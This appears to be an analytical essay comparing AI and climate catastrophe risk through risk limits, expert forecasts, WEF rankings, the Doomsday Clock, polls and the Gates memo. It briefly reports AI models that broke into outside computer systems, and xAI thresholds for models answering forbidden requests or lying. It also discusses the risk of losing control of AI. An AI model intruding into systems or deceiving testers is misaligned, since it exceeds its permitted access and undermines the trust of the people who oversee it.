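| 1 in 2,600 | Extinction from AI, XPT experts |
| **1 in 10,000** | **British limit for a member of the public's risk of death** |
| 1 in 20,000 | Extinction from AI, XPT superforecasters |
| 1 in 100,000 | Existential catastrophe from climate change, Ord |
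| **1 in 1,000,000** | **British level for a broadly acceptable risk of death** |

Even the most worried group in the table puts the AI risk within the insurers' limit. The AI risk exceeds the British limit for the public by the XPT experts' estimate, but is tolerable by the superforecasters' estimate. Ord's estimate of the climate risk is also tolerable, but it is ten times the broadly acceptable level. British regulators require companies to reduce risks between these two levels until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule would require action on both AI and climate, even if one risk were a hundred times the other.

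A limit is less helpful once both risks exceed it, because a government still has to decide where to spend first. Trust and colleagues call the choice of limit a value judgement and want governments to be open about who makes it.

### Numerical limits for AI

The main rules on advanced AI do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. California's law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to state the level at which severe risks would become intolerable.

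Most AI developers define the level of risk they won't accept by what a model can do. For example, they promise stronger safeguards before releasing a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Testers can check whether a model has reached such a limit, but the limit doesn't specify how likely a disaster is once the safeguards are in place, or what probability of disaster the company is willing to accept.

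Elon Musk's company xAI did publish numbers in August 2025. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests in tests, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. These are limits on behaviour, and the first is weaker than it sounds. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with a probability of

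1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 percent.

Safety limits in other industries combine the size of an accident with its frequency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk intolerable if a single industrial site is expected to have an accident that kills at least 50 people more than once in 5,000 years. California also uses a threshold of about 50 victims, but attaches no frequency to it. The superforecasters' 70 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 implies a yearly rate of about 5 percent, some 250 times the British limit. Much of that gap arises because the forecast covers all the world's AI systems, rather than a single site, and includes purely financial disasters.

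In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a system before they build it. He was following the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. According to a 1959 account by the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been above about 3 in a million. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38 percent, is more than a thousand times that. But Compton's colleagues could calculate how a nuclear reaction spreads through air, while an AI company would have to rely largely on its own staff's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that kind of estimate cannot justify policy. The staff would also have an interest in a low answer, and a regulator could reduce that conflict of interest by having outsiders make the estimate.

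### Scales that look like probabilities

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is probably the most quoted ranking that includes both AI and the climate. In August and September 2025, about 1,100 leaders and experts scored the likely impact of 33 risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the averages.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
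| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

These are ranks of average severity, so the fifth-ranked risk could be rated almost as severe as the first or much less severe. The World Economic Forum also asked about global risks in general, not catastrophes specifically. It defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, which includes many events that nearly everyone would survive. Climate and AI are also each split across several categories. Climate damage could count under extreme weather, Earth systems or food and water shortages, and AI could count under misinformation or cyber insecurity. The Forum offers this split as one explanation for AI's low two-year rank. Its other explanation is that respondents see the danger as distant.

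The survey also produced percentages, which are easier to misread. When asked which one risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 8 percent of respondents chose extreme weather and 4 percent chose AI. These figures measure the share of respondents who chose each risk, not the probability of a crisis. If every respondent had thought an AI crisis was 40 percent likely and a trade war 41 percent likely, none would have chosen AI.

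The Doomsday Clock combines AI, climate change and other risks into one setting, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes. In January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the closest the Clock has ever been to midnight, and listed nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI among the reasons. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* calls the Clock a metaphor, and the Bulletin says in answers to readers, reproduced by Middle East Transparent, that it is "not a forecasting tool".

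The Doomsday Clock is set in seconds, which suggests a measurement that nobody has made. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complains about this "faux precision" and recounts that the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original 1947 setting, seven minutes to midnight, because "it looked good to my eye". Each later setting depends on that choice. The Bulletin's board meets to judge whether the past year made the world more dangerous, and the Clock can still show that judgement.

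### What the public fears

In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked people to pick likely causes of human extinction from a list. Fifty-five percent chose nuclear war, 38 percent climate change and 17 percent AI. In April 2023 it asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that each of several threats would "cause the end of the human race". Sixty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 52 percent about climate change and 46 percent about AI.

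Climate change led AI by more than two to one in the first poll and by only six points in the second. Some of the difference may come from the samples, but the format must explain much of it. People who pick from a list name the threats that stand out most, while people who rate each threat separately can worry about all of them. A newspaper could cite the first poll to report that few people fear AI, or the second to report that nearly half do.

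When YouGov repeated the question about AI in June 2025, 43 percent of Americans were concerned, slightly fewer than in 2023, although AI systems had improved greatly in between. Opinion may have changed since then, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems.

These percentages measure how many people are concerned, not how likely either catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned, while someone who puts it at 10 percent might have stopped worrying because they cannot affect it. The polls do help explain what politicians respond to, since voters who fear both threats can support action on both.

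### Neglect and distraction

People who want AI risk to get more attention often compare it with climate change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told Reuters in May 2023 that AI might be the more urgent threat. He said he did not want to devalue climate change, but its remedy was clear, which was to stop burning carbon, while nobody knew what to do about AI. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change.

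Hinton's reason supports research on AI more than spending on AI in general, because another dollar spent on cutting emissions has a more predictable result. The argument that AI safety is neglected is stronger, since climate philanthropy is roughly 80 times the size of AI safety philanthropy. But it is about where new money should go, and doesn't justify taking money from climate work. AI companies could pay for far more safety research out of the hundreds of billions of dollars they invest each year in data centres.

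The opposite complaint is that talk of AI doom distracts people from more immediate problems. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

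This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about ministers and editors, who have a fixed amount of time. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about other harms *from AI*, so their result does not show whether fear of AI reduces concern about the climate.

The Covid-19 pandemic is a closer test, because it was a frightening new threat unrelated to emissions. Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found that their concern about climate change had hardly changed. Matthew Sisco and colleagues also found no drop in worry, but they found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose. A new danger may therefore draw attention away from an older one without making people less worried about it.

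Experts' concern about the environment has fallen recently, but AI does not appear to be the cause. In the World Economic Forum's two-year outlook, every environmental risk scored lower for severity than in the previous survey. The risks that climbed were mostly economic and geopolitical, such as trade conflict, recession and inflation, while AI stayed near the bottom. Trust and colleagues worry that climate change itself could distract governments, by keeping them so busy with floods, fires and food shortages that they stop cutting emissions.

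### The Gates memo

On 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo on climate change. He wrote that it would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but that "it will not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that a doomsday outlook had led climate campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions targets, and that health and prosperity were the best defence against a hotter world. He told reporters that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

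Most estimates of extinction risk support Gates. Ord, Halstead and the forecasters on Metaculus all consider it very unlikely that warming would kill everyone. The climate scientists who objected mostly did not dispute this. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania replied that developing countries face no greater threat than the climate crisis, and that Gates therefore had the relationship between warming and poverty backwards. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University compared the world's problems to a row of buckets that people are trying to fill, with climate change as a hole in every bucket. In her view, spending on health and on emissions cuts is harder to separate than the malaria example suggests, because warming also affects where malaria spreads.

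The critics are right that survival is a very low standard, because warming could kill millions of people and Gates's sentence would still be true. But his trade-off raises a fair question about how to spend limited aid. Another 0.1°C of warming does some damage to every health programme, but anyone who rejects the trade-off has to argue that this damage is larger than the burden of malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year.

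Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University predicted that opponents of climate policy would misuse Gates's memo. The next day President Trump announced that he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" and that Gates had admitted he was completely wrong. Gates called this a gigantic misreading. Gates had said that climate change would not end humanity, but Trump presented this as an admission that climate change was not a problem.
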